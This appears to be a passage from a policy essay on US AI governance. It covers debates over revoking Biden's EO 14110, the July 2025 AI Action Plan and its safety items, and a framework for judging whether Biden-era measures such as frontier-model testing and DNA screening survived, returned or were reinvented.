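No public document shows such a plan, and the public record mostly suggests there wasn't one. On 30 July 2024 a Commerce Department agency, responding to a question Biden had set in EO 14110, recommended against restricting open-weight models, the kind startups most depend on, at that time. Andreessen's firm doesn't seem to have taken the warning as final. That September it helped finance Safe Superintelligence, a new AI company that raised $1 billion before it had a product.

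Cruz made a better argument that doesn't depend on a private meeting. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he describes large companies exaggerating the danger of their own products, placing former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauding rules that only they can afford. Companies did ask for licensing in 2023, and people with ties to the industry and its funders did work on AI policy in Washington. But the reporting duty fell on the largest developers and spared nearly everyone else, which weighs against the claim that it protected them from competition. Cruz could reply that officials might lower the threshold later, once the reporting system existed.

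The Biden administration had called the companies' pledges a first step toward binding obligations, and in its last week it published the diffusion rule, which capped chip sales to most of the world. The prediction that heavier rules would follow was therefore reasonable, and for chips it came true. It is much less clear that heavier rules for models were coming, since Congress would have had to pass them.

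Biden's officials replied that they had done very little to slow the technology. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, said in early 2025 that the administration had been laying a foundation for systems it expected to arrive after it left office. He thought it made sense to build institutions first and make the harder decisions once officials understood what they were regulating. This answers the charge about cost but partly concedes the one about signals, because laying a foundation implies that more regulation could follow.

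Andreessen's firm also has a proposal of its own. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025) argues for regulating harmful uses instead of model development, much as IBM did in 2023. That would suit a startup, but like IBM's plan, it deals poorly with a model that could help make a pathogen.

By 2026, some AI executives who had wanted the order gone and backed deregulation were calling Trump's improvised restrictions worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Their complaint doesn't measure how much Biden's rules burdened companies, but it suggests that companies find predictable paperwork easier to handle than a sudden call from the Commerce Department.

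### Whether the revocation left the country unprepared

Others make the opposite charge, that Biden had been building a way to anticipate dangerous AI abilities, that Trump wrecked it, and that the country was worse off when Mythos appeared in April 2026. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office while it prepared the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made an early version of this charge on the day of the revocation, as the title of the Center for American Progress' *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order* indicates.

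The administration looked unprepared. On 5 May 2026 Politico reported on a 16-page draft order with a system for reviewing models before release. The next day Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said future models might have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". By that evening the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had backed away from the idea. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game* (Bailey, 2026) describes an administration "caught flat-footed". Bailey writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, so Biden's allies aren't the only critics. He thinks Biden's ideas about testing and sharing information "deserved refinement, not rejection".

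But Bailey also points out that the technical work survived, so Axios exaggerated when it wrote that Trump had spent his first year "systematically dismantling every meaningful AI safety effort" of Biden's. The testing institute kept working under a new name. Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Congress had approved up to $10 million for it that January, the same ceiling as in 2024, and it was too small for its job under both presidents.

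Several of the worst problems came from three later mistakes that Trump could have avoided while still revoking EO 14110. Bailey blames the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in March 2026, because a company with that label can't easily brief the government on what its next model will do. Collin Burns, who briefly directed the testing center in April, had worked at Anthropic, and officials told reporters they had not known of his appointment. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) points to cuts in the government's security teams.

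The revocation itself deprived the government of the compulsory reports. The draft rule on large training runs might have given officials a few months' warning of a model like Mythos, along with the results of its developer's tests for hacking ability. Officials would still have needed someone to read the reports and a plan for acting on them, and a court might have struck down the rule by then. Critics are right that the country lost something useful, but they probably overstate how much better prepared Biden's order would have left it.

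### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

EO 14179 had called for an action plan within 180 days, and the White House released one on 23 July 2025. Sacks, science adviser Michael Kratsios, and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser, signed it. Dean Ball was the main staff drafter, according to Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. The plan groups its recommendations to agencies under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

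Most of Trump's AI Action Plan is about building and using more AI. The White House wanted faster permits for data centers, more electricity, exports of American systems to allies, and support for open-weight models. It asked agencies to find regulations that hindered AI. It also called for a review of every FTC investigation begun under Biden, to make sure none relied on legal theories that would "unduly burden AI innovation". Fifteen months later, the FTC under Trump was demanding documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

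The plan's safety items take up only a few pages, but they are more substantial than its reputation suggests. The plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends a research program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (how a model arrives at its output), control (keeping an AI system within limits even if it behaves badly), and robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make it fail).

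They also want the Commerce Department's center to work with developers to test frontier models for hacking and weapons risks. On biosecurity, they would have the government enforce DNA screening for institutions with federal research funding, "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

### Three kinds of influence

Several of these items look like Biden's. A resemblance between an old measure and a new one can come about in three ways:

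- **Survival.** The measure never stops, although officials may rename or trim it.
- **Return.** Officials drop the measure, and they or their successors later bring it back, drawing on the earlier version.
- **Reinvention.** Officials arrive at a similar measure for their own reasons, without using the earlier one. Strictly speaking this isn't influence at all.

Four kinds of evidence help to tell them apart.

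| Evidence | Survival | Return | Reinvention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | The same body keeps doing the work | The work stops, then the same or another body resumes it | A body with no connection to the first |
| Text | The new document names or amends the old one | It repeats distinctive wording, or corrects a specific fault | It shares only the field's common vocabulary |
| Staff | The same people stay | People from the first effort return or advise | Different people |
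| Stated reason | To continue or improve existing work | To fill a gap left by the repeal | A new event or a different goal |

An institution's continued work is the best evidence that a policy survived, because a gap in that work is easy to see. Shared wording and staff are more useful for telling whether a later administration revived an earlier policy or developed a similar one independently, though both can mislead. For example, two administrations may use the same phrase because each took it from AI companies. Officials' stated reasons are the weakest evidence, since few officials will admit to copying a predecessor they have denounced.

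| Item in the Action Plan | Biden-era precedent | Main evidence | Most likely kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models for national security risks | AI Safety Institute and its 2024 agreements | The same institution, renamed seven weeks earlier | Survival |
| NIST's AI consortium | The consortium that joined the institute's work in 2024 | The plan names it | Survival |
| Testbeds for AI at the Energy Department | EO 14110 told the department to develop them | The same department and the same term | Probably survival |
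| DNA screening for federally funded research | The April 2024 framework | The plan corrects that framework's reliance on suppliers' own statements | Return, still unfinished |
| Research on interpretability, control and robustness | A National Science Foundation program on safe AI systems, 2023 | Overlapping subjects, but a new program with a military reason | Probably reinvention |
| An event where outsiders test AI systems | A public red-teaming event in August 2023, with White House support | Only the resemblance | Impossible to tell |

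Testing is the clearest case. The stated reason for it did change, but national security was already part of it under Biden. The drafters wanted to test American models partly to preview what foreign adversaries would soon have, and Goldman contrasts Trump's focus on national security with Biden's on ethics and existential danger. But Biden's institute had spent 2024 testing models' abilities in hacking and biology, and his lawyers had justified the reporting duty as a matter of national defense.

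DNA screening is harder to classify. It would count as a measure that survived with revisions if the replacement framework Trump ordered in May 2025 had appeared on time. Because the framework did not, screening is better described as a measure that officials dropped and then promised to bring back.

DARPA ran a program on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, mostly during Trump's first term, so the drafters could cite a Republican precedent for interpretability research. They argue that the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behavior nobody can predict, which would be a good reason for the research no matter who proposed it first.

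The evidence on staff is mixed. Ball came from outside government and had not worked on Biden's policies, but the center that would do much of the testing was Biden's institute, renamed.
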